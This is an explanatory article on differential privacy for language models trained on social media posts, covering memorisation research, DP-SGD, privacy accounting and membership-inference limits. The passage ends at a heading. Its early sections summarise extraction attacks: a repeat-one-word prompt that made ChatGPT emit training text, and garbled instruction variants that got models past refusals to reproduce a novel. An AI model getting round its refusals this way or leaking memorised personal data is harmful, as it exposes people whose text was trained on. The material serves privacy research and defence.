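# Differential privacy for language models trained on social media text: what it protects for people, posts and relationships

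## What does differential privacy promise about personal posts?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one unit of its input data. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006 for statistical databases. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it as a technology for quantifying the risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. In language model training, the result is the trained model. The developer chooses which unit to protect, and this choice causes most of the difficulty with social media data. The unit can be a run of text, a document, everything one person wrote, or a relationship between two people.

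A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it gives high probability to text that people wrote. They collect much of that text from the web, including social media, and split it into training examples, often fixed-length runs of tokens called sequences.

### Ana, Ben and the follow graph

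Ana is an invented user who has written 40 posts on a social network, which fill 12 training sequences. One post contains her phone number because she was selling a bicycle. Ben replied to another post, asking how her knee was after the surgery, which she had never mentioned online. Ana follows Ben, Carla and Deniz, and her profile page lists all three. Carla's page lists her followers, so the tie between Ana and Carla is visible on two pages. Ben and Deniz hide their followers.

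```
              Ben
               |
   Carla ---- Ana ---- Deniz
```

In this graph, each person is a node and each relationship between two people is an edge. A node's degree is the number of edges that touch it, so Ana has degree three and Ben has degree one. (Following has a direction, which the drawing doesn't show.) The graph contains no text. The phone number and the surgery are in posts, and the tie to Carla is a single edge that appears in two pieces of text. A scraper that copies the site's pages collects both the text and the relationships.

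### What a model can give away

A model memorises when it retains specific training text that it could not have predicted from general patterns. If a model reliably completes Ana's advertisement with her phone number, it has memorised the number, because general patterns of English don't predict the digits. By contrast, correctly completing "the capital of France is" reveals nothing about any one web page. Extraction means recovering training text from a model by querying it.

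Membership inference is the more modest attack: deciding whether a given text or relationship was in the training data. For a post about bicycles the answer hardly matters. For a post in a forum for patients of one clinic, having posted there is the sensitive fact. The usual method starts from perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text of n tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1}\cdot\frac{1}{p_2}\cdots\frac{1}{p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

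Here p₁ is the probability the model gives the first token, p₂ the probability it gives the second token after the first, and so on to the end of the text. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1. An unusually low value suggests that the model was trained on the text, but it could also mean that the text is easy to predict, like a list of the numbers from 1 to 100. Better attacks therefore compare the value with a baseline, such as a smaller model's perplexity on the same text.

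Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. Given the sentence up to the first few digits, the model supplied the rest. Neither excess capacity nor overfitting explains this, because the model was far too small to store all its training data and the team stopped training before it began to overfit. They also extracted credit card numbers from a model trained on the emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Of the remedies they tried, only training with DP removed the problem completely, and it reduced accuracy somewhat.

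In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) then attacked a model built by others, OpenAI's GPT-2, whose training text came from web pages linked on Reddit. They generated 600,000 samples, ranked them by membership inference and checked 1,800 by hand. Of these, 604 contained verbatim training text, and 16 gave contact details of private individuals. One sample contained the usernames of six people in a chat that occurred in a single training document, revealing who was talking to whom as well as what they wrote. Some of the recovered text had since disappeared from the web. Deleting her advertisement after the scrape would not have removed Ana's number from the model.

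*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of memorisation, because attackers do not usually have the training data. A text is discoverably memorised if the model completes it when prompted with the words that preceded it in the training data. It is extractably memorised if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that produces it. ChatGPT at first seemed to reveal almost no training text. When the team asked it to repeat a single word forever, it eventually stopped responding like a chatbot and began to output training text. With $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 verbatim examples. Of the outputs they tested for personal details, 16.9% contained memorised ones.

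That trick worked on only one model, but a follow-up test by Nasr and colleagues matters more in the long run. They prompted ChatGPT with the openings of passages it had already emitted, and it completed 3.5% of them. A related model with less conversational tuning completed 75%. The chat training had apparently hidden the memorised text without removing it.

Later safeguards do not reliably stop models from reproducing their training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening words of a novel and an instruction to continue it verbatim, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, producing 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the team had sent many garbled variants of the instruction,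 after which Claude produced 95.8% of the book and GPT-4.1 only 4.0%. Most of the experiments, across eleven books in copyright, recovered a tenth of the text or less.

A famous novel is a poor stand-in for Ana's advertisement, though, because the web contains many copies of it and quotations from it. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) studied a closer case in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*. They located 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in the training data of Pythia, a family of open research models, and prompted the models with up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded each one. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of these items exactly. The rate was about 20% for email addresses and 3 to 5% for phone numbers. So somebody who already had the start of Ana's post would probably not have been able to extract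 her number from a model of that size.

A model can leak personal data even when the prompt contains none. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports experiments that prompted GPT-J-6B, another open model, 5,000 times with only an empty email header. The replies contained on average 374 distinct addresses that appear in the Enron emails in the model's training data.

Repetition raises the risk that a model will reproduce personal details, but it is only a rough guide. In the GPT-2 experiments, the largest model reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times in one test document. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) further trained existing models on hospital discharge letters. Names appeared only in the text the models read, never in the text they had to write, but the training still increased the models'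 confidence in those names. How often a name occurred explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the team could extract it.

Memorisation and extraction are harder to measure than the percentages suggest. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves that standard memorisation scores and the success of extraction do not control each other. It constructs one mechanism that scores as memorised although nobody can extract the secret, and another from which the secret can be fully extracted although no score based on prediction error detects a problem. Passing the usual tests is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A large part of differential privacy's appeal is that its guarantee does not depend on guessing the attack.

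### The definition

A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two adjacent datasets S and S′ and any set O of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(S)\in O]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in O]+\delta$$

Private training adds random noise, so the same dataset can produce different models, each with some probability. Suppose S contains the sequence with Ana's phone number and S′ lacks it, and let O be the set of models that complete her advertisement with the right number. Under the inequality, the probability that training on S produces a model in O is at most e^ε times the probability that training on S′ does, plus a small δ. The same limit holds with S and S′ swapped.

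Suppose a model trained without the sequence would produce the number one time in ten million, about the rate of blind guessing at seven digits. With ε = 2 the factor is 7.4, so training on the sequence can raise the chance to at most 7.4 in ten million, plus δ. The factor is 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. Together, ε and δ make up the privacy budget. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) reports that the inventors of DP consider an ε of up to 1 safe. It adds that even a small positive ε does not protect perfectly and that the guarantee weakens as ε grows.

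The slack δ has to be tiny. An algorithm that picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, because changing a single record alters the outcome with probability 1/n. Yet it exposes somebody's record every time. *Private Uniform Language Generation* (2026), a theoretical paper that uses the definition above, therefore requires δ to shrink faster than 1/n as the dataset grows.

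The guarantee holds for any set of models O, so it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. It also holds whatever people do with the model afterwards, as long as they don't go back to the training data. For example, the guarantee is the same after a million prompts as after one. In practice, developers obtain the guarantee by clipping each example's influence on training and adding noise.

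### Adjacency and the privacy unit

The promise described so far depends on which datasets count as adjacent, meaning that they differ by one unit. The privacy unit is whatever the adjacency rule adds, removes or changes. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists three versions of the rule. Under add-or-remove adjacency, one dataset has a unit that the other lacks. Under zero-out adjacency, a blank replaces the unit. Under replace-one adjacency, a different unit replaces it. This amounts to a removal and an addition, so the same ε is roughly twice as strong a promise as under add-or-remove adjacency.

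The choice of unit can matter much more than a factor of two. The DP experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) treated the unit as essential information about any deployment because it determines what and whom the system protects. In *VaultGemma*, the VaultGemma Team at Google (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model with ε of at most 2, using a sequence of 1,024 tokens as the unit. To fill the sequences, they joined short documents and split long ones. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts as a separate unit. This is record-level privacy, meaning DP whose unit is one training example, so the guarantee does not directly describe how well a person is protected.

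User-level privacy treats everything attributed to one person as a single unit. Suppose two developers train on Ana's network and both announce ε = 2, one per sequence and the other per user. The two promises give about the same protection to her phone number, which occurs in one sequence, but very different protection to something that runs through all her posts, such as where she works. The per-user promise limits the effect of all 12 sequences together to a factor of 7.4. The per-sequence promise can be extended to 12 sequences by applying the inequality 12 times (called group privacy), but the factor becomes e^24, or about 26 billion, which is too large to rule out anything of interest. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that guarantees under different units are generally not comparable, and that converting from examples to users can give a loose bound.

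| Privacy unit | What S′ lacks | What S′ still contains about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| One sequence | The sequence with her phone number | Her other 11 sequences, Ben's reply, both pages that show the tie to Carla |
| One user, by authorship | All 12 sequences and her profile page | Ben's reply, Carla's list of followers |
| One relationship | The tie to Carla, wherever it occurs | Her posts, Ben's reply, her ties to Ben and Deniz |

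Ben's reply is in the last column of every row. If the developer attributes each text to its author, the reply belongs to Ben's unit, and the guarantee limits what the model can reveal because of Ben's writing. Information about Ana's surgery gets the same protection as Ben's other data, which may be ample if he is the only person who mentioned it, but Ana's own unit doesn't contribute to that protection.

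User-level privacy also requires knowing who wrote each text. A platform has account names, though one person may hold two accounts and a family may share one. A developer who scrapes the open web often has no author labels. Carlini and colleagues raised this problem in their GPT-2 work and added that protecting individual web pages is no easy substitute, because a person's contact details may appear on several of them.

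### Where the promise stops

The inequality compares two training runs and does not restrict what both resulting models can do. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of strangers' posts that people who complain about crutches in March and praise a physiotherapist in April have usually had an operation. Someone shows it two such posts by Ana, and it correctly infers that she has had one. It would have done the same if her posts had never been in the training data. Ana may consider this a leak, but DP does not, and could not sensibly do so, because a model that failed to learn such patterns would be useless.

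A model can also reveal a fact while its privacy guarantee holds, because several people wrote about that fact. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a family whose members each discuss one relative's medical condition. User-level privacy still gives that fact some protection, but less than if only one person had mentioned it.

Facts that are easy to guess are a separate problem. There are millions of possible phone numbers, but only two possible answers to whether Ana had knee surgery. Suppose an attacker would extract the right answer from one in five models trained without the relevant text. Ignoring δ, training on that text with ε = 2 could raise the success rate to as much as 89%. In Che and colleagues' formal version of this point, DP controls extraction up to a threshold that depends on how guessable the secret was beforehand. A privacy budget that protects a long random password very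 well may therefore do little to protect the answer to a yes-or-no question about somebody's health.

Differential privacy does not address whether the developer should have had Ana's posts in the first place, because the noise is added during training, after the developer has collected and stored the text. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection*, an August 2024 explainer from the campaign group, objects to the collection of people's writing for training without their knowledge or agreement. European data protection law requires a lawful basis for processing personal data. The group thinks that a company's "legitimate interest" is the only basis that could apply to training, and that indiscriminate scraping fails the test. This is an advocate's reading of the law, and a developer would dispute it, but the size of ε does not affect who is right about consent. Ana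 put her number online for people who might want a bicycle. DP can make it very unlikely that a chatbot repeats the number to a stranger, but the developer would still have used her post without asking her.

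## How does DP-SGD count its privacy budget?

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) set out the standard version in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. It limits each example's influence at every training step, where that influence is easy to bound, and adds noise at each step. They argued that adding noise only to the finished model would be simpler but would ruin the model. Nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can shift the final parameters, so the noise would have to cover the worst case.

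### One training step

Training starts from the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. Training moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction, over and over, with a fresh batch of examples each time. One step of DP-SGD goes like this:

1. Go through all N training examples and put each one in the batch with probability q, independently of the others. The expected batch size is B = qN.
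2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its norm (its length as a vector) exceeds a fixed limit C, scale it down until its norm is C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add random noise to every entry of the sum, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by B and move the parameters against the result, at a learning rate η.

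In symbols, with θ for the parameters:

$$\bar g_i=\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)},\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Big)$$

Take a toy model with two parameters, C = 1, and a batch of three sequences.

| Sequence | Gradient | Norm | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's bicycle advertisement | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| A post by Carla | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
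| A post by Deniz | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |
| Sum | (3.3, 1.6) | | (0.9, −0.6) |

Ana's gradient is long because the model predicts her phone number badly. Without clipping, removing her sequence would move the sum by 5. With clipping, removing it moves the sum from (0.9, −0.6) to (0.3, −1.4), a distance of 1. DP-SGD then adds noise with σ = 0.614. If the draws are −0.5 and 0.7, the noisy sum with her sequence included is (0.4, 0.1). DP-SGD divides this by 3 and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Anyone looking at the noisy sum would have a hard time telling whether Ana's advertisement was in the batch.

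Clipping can distort the sum of the gradients. In the toy batch, the second entry of the sum was positive before clipping and is negative after it. Abadi and colleagues warn that too small a C can make the average point in quite the wrong direction, while a large C requires more noise. They suggest the median norm of the unclipped gradients as a reasonable value for C.

The sensitivity of the sum is the most it can change when one unit changes, which here is C. Developers often clip gradients in ordinary training to keep it stable, but they can clip the average of the whole batch, which would still let one extreme example determine the average's direction. Private training has to clip gradients before adding them together, so the code needs a separate gradient for every example, which slows training. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), which describes the software library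 behind VaultGemma, reports that a transformer of about 100 million parameters trained at 62% of its normal speed.

Per-example clipping also determines the privacy unit. Each of Ana's 12 sequences can change the sum by up to C, so if all 12 landed in the same batch, together they could change it by up to 12C. To make Ana the unit, the developer would have to combine the gradients from all her text and clip the result once. VaultGemma's developers clipped per sequence, so an advertisement like Ana's would share one limit of C with any strangers' text they had joined to it in the same sequence.

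### From one step to 100,000

The *VaultGemma* report gives enough settings to follow how the privacy budget is counted. It does not give the number of sequences, so the last three rows are estimates based on dividing its 13 trillion training tokens into sequences of 1,024 tokens.

| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, T | 100,000 | published |
| Expected batch size, B | 517,989 | published |
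| Noise multiplier, σ | 0.614 | published |
| Privacy budget | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | published |
| Number of sequences, N | about 12.7 billion | estimate |
| Sampling rate, q = B/N | about 4 × 10⁻⁵ | estimate |
| Expected uses of each sequence, qT | about 4 | estimate |

Start with a single noisy sum, and an attacker who knows every gradient in it except Ana's. The attacker has to choose between two bell curves whose centres lie at most C apart, each with standard deviation σC. Adding noise of this kind is called the Gaussian mechanism. For one release, the smallest δ that goes with each ε is

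$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sigma}-\sigma\varepsilon\right)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma}-\sigma\varepsilon\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Putting in σ = 0.614 and VaultGemma's δ gives an ε of about 11, or a factor of more than 70,000. That is no protection worth having, and it is the cost of using Ana's sequence once. Training uses it about four times.

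The guarantee still holds because the attacker does not know which steps used her sequence. At each step, it has a probability q of only about 1 in 25,000 of being in the batch. If her sequence is in the dataset, the noisy sum follows the second bell curve with probability q and the first with probability 1 − q, whereas if it is not, the sum always follows the first. Even a sum exactly at the centre of the second curve, where her gradient would put it on average, is only about 1.0001 times as likely with her sequence in the dataset as without it. This is called privacy amplification by subsampling, and it depends on keeping the sampling secret.

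Composition combines the privacy losses from all 100,000 steps. The simplest method adds up the ε values and, separately, the δ values. A standard amplification rule turns a per-step ε into ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), which lowers 11 to about 1.4, so the total over the run is about 140,000. This total is far too high because an (ε, δ) pair describes a near-worst case, and simple addition assumes a near-worst case at every step, although almost every step reveals next to nothing.

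A privacy accountant is a procedure that does this sum more carefully. It works with the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of an output o with and without the unit:

$$c(o)=\ln\frac{\Pr[A(S)=o]}{\Pr[A(S')=o]}$$

The noise makes this loss random. It is usually close to zero, sometimes negative, and very occasionally large. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, which computes a quantity α(λ) = ln E[e^{λc}] for each step and a range of values of λ. Here E is the average over the noise and the sampling. These quantities add up across steps, and the total converts back into a budget:

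$$\delta=\min_{\lambda}\;\exp\Big(\sum_{t}\alpha_t(\lambda)-\lambda\varepsilon\Big)$$

For a run with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best earlier composition theorem gave ε = 9.34 after 10,000 steps, while the moments accountant gave 1.26. Quadrupling the number of steps about doubled the moments accountant's figure, to 2.55, so in this range the budget grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

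Ilya Mironov, one of the paper's authors, published a closely related framework called Rényi DP in 2017. It bounds the same moments under the name Rényi divergence, and it became a common way to account for DP-SGD. Both methods lose some tightness when they convert moments back into ε and δ. Newer accountants avoid most of this by keeping the whole privacy loss distribution, a numerical record of how likely each size of privacy loss is. Losses add across steps, so the accountant can combine the steps' distributions numerically and calculate the budget from the result. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) applied both kinds of accountant to one run with 10,000 steps, σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Rényi DP gave an upper bound on ε of 3.43, and the privacy loss distribution gave one of 1.96. The training and noise were the same in both cases, so the difference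 came entirely from the accounting. VaultGemma's ε of 2.0 was calculated with the newer kind of accountant.

An algorithm that publishes one random record in full has a δ of 1/N, and on the estimate above, VaultGemma's δ is slightly larger than that. This is less alarming than it sounds, because with Gaussian noise there is no single event in which everything leaks. One training run satisfies a curve of (ε, δ) pairs, so VaultGemma's developers could have reported a smaller δ with a larger ε. Since ε = 2.0 is one point on that curve, comparing it with another model's ε makes sense only at a similar δ.

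### Why prompting costs nothing

The accountant charges only for the noisy sums, because they are the only place where the training data enter. The parameter update is a calculation on a noisy sum, and the finished model is a calculation on all of them. A chatbot's answer to a prompt is one more. DP covers every such calculation, a property called post-processing. The proof is short. Take any set of answers that would reveal Ana's number, and collect all the models that could give one of them. That collection is a set of outputs of training, and the inequality already holds for every such set. (If the chatbot picks its words at random, the same argument applies to each way the random draws could fall.)

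The privacy guarantee covers an attacker with the full parameters as well as one who can only send prompts. It also covers an attacker who saw every noisy sum during training, although developers normally release only the final model. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that hiding the intermediate steps does not improve the guarantee in general, though it might for particular loss functions.

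The exemption ends when anyone uses the data again. If the developer later fine-tunes the model on Ana's posts (trains it further on them), or connects it to a search tool that pastes her posts into the prompt, the original budget does not cover any resulting leaks. The reverse mistake, assuming that a budget for fine-tuning also covers earlier training, is probably more common. A developer can fine-tune an ordinary model with DP-SGD, as *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) describes for companies, but the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, not anything the model memorised in its original training.

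### Why the batches are so large

A batch of half a million sequences would be unusual in ordinary training at this scale but is nearly unavoidable in private training, because the noise added in step 5 is the same size however many gradients are in the sum. VaultGemma has about a billion parameters, and each gets its own noise draw, so the noise vector has a length of about 0.614 × √10⁹, or 19,400 times C. The sum of 512 clipped gradients has a length of at most 512C, even if they all point the same way, which is far smaller than the noise. With 517,989 gradients, the maximum is 27 times the length of the noise. Real gradients agree much less than that, but their sum may still be large enough to train the model despite the noise.

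McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, use the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size when the clipping norm C is set to 1. They trained BERT-family models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of this ratio, and fitted a function that predicts the loss from model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio. A privacy accountant gives the noise-batch ratio for any privacy budget and dataset size, so they can use the fitted function to estimate how best to allocate a given amount of computing power.

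Optimal private models are much smaller than optimal ordinary ones. Training computation is proportional to model size times the number of tokens processed, so a bigger model leaves less computation for big batches. At 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for the best ordinary one. Ordinary training does well with about 20 tokens per parameter, but for ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues recommend between 1,000 and 100,000. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or about 53,000 per parameter.

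More computing power eventually stops helping. A larger batch raises the sampling rate q, which weakens the amplification, so σ must increase to keep the same ε. The increase is slight for small batches, but past a certain size σ has to grow in proportion to the batch, and the noise-batch ratio stops improving. With 100 million people contributing one sequence each and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues put this limit at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Training a billion-parameter model optimally would take something like a billion people's data, with a generous ε of about 10. Loosening the budget also helps less than expected. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no useful guarantee about membership, the best ratio of tokens to parameters appeared closer to the ratio for ε = 1 than to the ratio for ordinary training.

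These experiments simulated large batches by changing the noise while keeping the batch size at 1,024, so the predictions for VaultGemma's scale were extrapolated. Google's team refitted the laws with some changes, and VaultGemma's final loss came within 1% of the prediction.

### How a stated budget can be wrong

Abadi and colleagues formed batches by shuffling the data and cutting it into equal pieces, but they analysed independent sampling (Poisson sampling, the procedure in step 1) because it was easier. Many developers have since done the same. They shuffle because hardware works best with batches of a fixed size and because large datasets are slow to read in random order.

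In the run that Chua and colleagues used to compare accountants, Poisson sampling gave an ε below 1.96. With the same noise but shuffled batches, the true ε was above 10.99. Without any shuffling it was about 10.997, so shuffling barely lowered ε.

The proof uses an artificial dataset in which every gradient is −1 except Ana's, which is +1. The developer shuffles the data and cuts it into batches of size b. Before noise is added, every batch sums to −b except hers, which sums to −b + 2, or to −b + 1 if the developer blanked out her sequence. Either way, her batch has a different sum from the rest, and when the noise is small the attacker can find it. The attacker then knows which step contained her sequence or the blank, and only has to judge whether the gap is 2 or 1. Under Poisson sampling, by contrast, the other examples in a batch carry no information about whether hers is there.

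*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap on real datasets by training models with shuffled batches and attacking them. For an image classifier with a stated ε of 1.0, the attack proved an actual ε of at least 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000 it proved only 0.96, which is consistent with the stated value. The largest gaps with ordinary shuffling were about fourfold. For a variant that forms the batches first and then shuffles their order, the attack proved an actual ε of at least 1.0 at a stated ε of 0.1. Many of the gaps appeared only with small batches and an attacker with unusual powers, so the practical danger to a model trained with huge batches may be modest. Even so, the stated ε is not a guarantee. McKenna and colleagues write in their description of JAX-Privacy that substituting shuffling for Poisson sampling "invalidates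 the privacy guarantee". They also point out that such errors are easy to miss, because a bug that weakens privacy tends to improve the model. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large-scale implementations still shuffle.

VaultGemma does not have this problem. According to *VaultGemma*'s launch announcement, the team began with uniform batches and then switched to Poisson sampling, padding batches that were too small and truncating those that were too large. Padding with blank examples does not affect the privacy guarantee, but truncation can weaken it slightly, because removing Ana's sequence from an overfull batch lets another one in, and the gradient sum can then move by 2C. Chua, Kumar and their co-authors proposed making truncation very rare and adding its probability, suitably scaled, to δ. Judging by its hardware layout, VaultGemma appears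 to have room for 524,288 sequences per step, almost nine standard deviations above the expected batch size. Under the proposed formula, truncation would add roughly 10⁻¹² to δ, about 1% of the total.

The Poisson analysis also assumes that nobody sees the batch sizes, as Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026) note in *Counting on Dummies*. This is usually a reasonable assumption in one company's data centre, but when many phones send their contributions to a server, the server can count the messages. To hide the count, they mix in a random number of blank contributions. With enough blanks, the extra privacy loss in their tests was less than 1%.

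### What the count leaves out

Even correct accounting covers only the training run, not the steps before it. VaultGemma, for example, uses the same non-private tokeniser as Google's other models. A tokeniser splits text into tokens. It learns its vocabulary from text by giving frequent strings a token of their own, so the vocabulary can reveal what that text contained. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, give the example of "davidjl", a string from a Reddit user's data that is a token in OpenAI's tokenisers. They trained tokenisers on web data and tried to tell which datasets had gone into them. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, their best attack ranked a dataset that was in the training text above one that wasn't 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell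 Training Tales*, found that such attacks rely on rare tokens that one dataset uses heavily. Capping each website's contribution at best weakened the attack, and none of the defences they tested brought it down to guessing at realistic vocabulary sizes.

This poses little risk to Ana, because her number occurs only once and VaultGemma's tokeniser splits numbers into digits. The attacks detect whole datasets, so the patients' forum is more worrying, particularly if its members use distinctive vocabulary.

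VaultGemma's guarantee applies to sequences "after sampling and packing", meaning after the team had filtered the documents, chosen how often to repeat them and cut them to length. It compares two sets of finished sequences, one of which has a blank where the other has text. It does not compare the web as it was with a web on which Ana never posted. Without her posts, the text packed after them might have shifted, changing several sequences at once. Filtering each document separately doesn't cause this problem, but removing duplicates does, because deleting one copy can bring another back in.

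Tuning can also add to the privacy budget, because developers usually try several learning rates or clipping limits and keep the best, and that choice depends on the data. The VaultGemma team trained seven models for each combination of model size and noise level to fit its scaling laws, but the budget it published is for the final run's settings. If the earlier runs used the same sequences, a complete account would include them too. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) describes the simplest method, which is to add the ε and δ of every run. Another method treats the tuning runs as extra passes over the data within one long run, so the total grows more slowly than the sum. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) observes that developers often ignore the privacy loss from tuning, but also proves that this loss is smaller for DP-SGD than the general theorems suggest.

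## How much does the budget limit extraction and membership inference?

Correctly calculated values of ε and δ limit how successful any attack can be. For membership inference, the limit depends on the privacy budget and on how many false alarms the attacker will accept. For extraction, it depends on the budget and on how easily someone could have guessed the secret without the model.

### From the definition to a limit on membership inference

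Consider an attacker who has the finished model and wants to know whether Ana's bicycle advertisement was in the training data. Any method of deciding divides the possible models into those that lead to the answer "yes" and those that lead to "no". Let O be the set of "yes" models, S the dataset with the advertisement and S′ the dataset without it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that training on S produces a model in O, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the same probability for S′. Putting these into the definition of DP gives

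$$\text{TPR}\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta$$

The definition also holds with S and S′ swapped, and for the set of "no" models. That gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε(1 − TPR) + δ, which rearranges to a mirror image of the limit above:

$$\text{TPR}\;\le\; 1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta-\text{FPR})$$

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) proves that these limits are together equivalent to the definition of differential privacy. DP is therefore exactly a restriction on membership inference, even by an attacker who knows every other training example.

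At a false-positive rate of 1%, ε = 2 limits a membership inference attack to a true-positive rate of 7.4%, which is 1% multiplied by e^ε. At ε = 8, the same calculation gives 2,981%, so it sets no limit. A second bound, 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false-positive rate), still applies, but it allows a true-positive rate of up to 99.97%.

Suppose an attack targets a million users of Ana's network, 1,000 of whom have each written one post in the patients' forum. With ε = 2, an attack with a false-positive rate of 1% for every user flags on average at most 74 of the patients, along with about 10,000 other people, so a flag is weak evidence that someone is a patient. With ε = 8, the worst-case attack has a false-positive rate of about 0.03% and flags nearly all the patients and only about 335 others.

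Researchers often summarise an attack by its advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Ignoring δ, the largest advantage that DP allows is

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}=\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$$

A membership inference attacker's advantage is the share of members it correctly flags minus the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Under differential privacy, this advantage can be at most 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.76 at ε = 2, where an attacker at that limit flags 88% of members and 12% of non-members. At ε = 8 the limit is 0.999.

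Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, say there is still no standard way to choose ε. They suggest setting a limit on an attacker's final odds and calculating ε from it. For instance, a developer might let an attacker's estimate of the chance that Ana posted in the forum rise from 1% to at most 5%. The odds then rise from 1:99 to 1:19, a factor of 5.2, so ε can be at most ln 5.2, or about 1.65.

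### Why a single pair overstates the risk

The 99.97% figure is the highest true-positive rate that the pair (ε, δ) alone allows. Some algorithm with that budget could leak that much, but DP-SGD normally leaks less. Each pair on a training run's (ε, δ) curve gives its own limit on the true-positive rate, and the rate cannot exceed the lowest of these limits.

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) describes this curve with a trade-off function f. For a false-positive rate α, f(α) is the lowest rate of missed members that any attack can achieve, so 1 − f(α) is the highest possible true-positive rate. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) calculates the curve for an image classifier trained with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the full curve limits the true-positive rate to 61%, while the (ε,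 δ) pair alone allows more than 99.9%.

They recommend that developers report one number, μ, instead. It describes an attacker who has to tell apart two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres μ apart, for which

$$1-f(\alpha)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\mu\big)$$

The table uses their conversion from ε to μ at δ = 10⁻⁵. Both limits are for a false-positive rate of 1%.

| ε | Highest TPR, from the pair alone | μ | Highest TPR, from the Gaussian curve |
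|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.50 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.92 | 8.0% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1.67 | 26% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 2.00 | 37% |

The Gaussian curve is an approximation for DP-SGD. Gomez and colleagues found it very accurate for runs with a noise multiplier of at least 2 and at least 400 steps. VaultGemma's multiplier was 0.614, so the last column may be inaccurate for it, and a more reliable figure would require its developers to publish the curve from their own accountant. Comparing budgets also requires δ, because under this conversion a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

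### The limit on extraction

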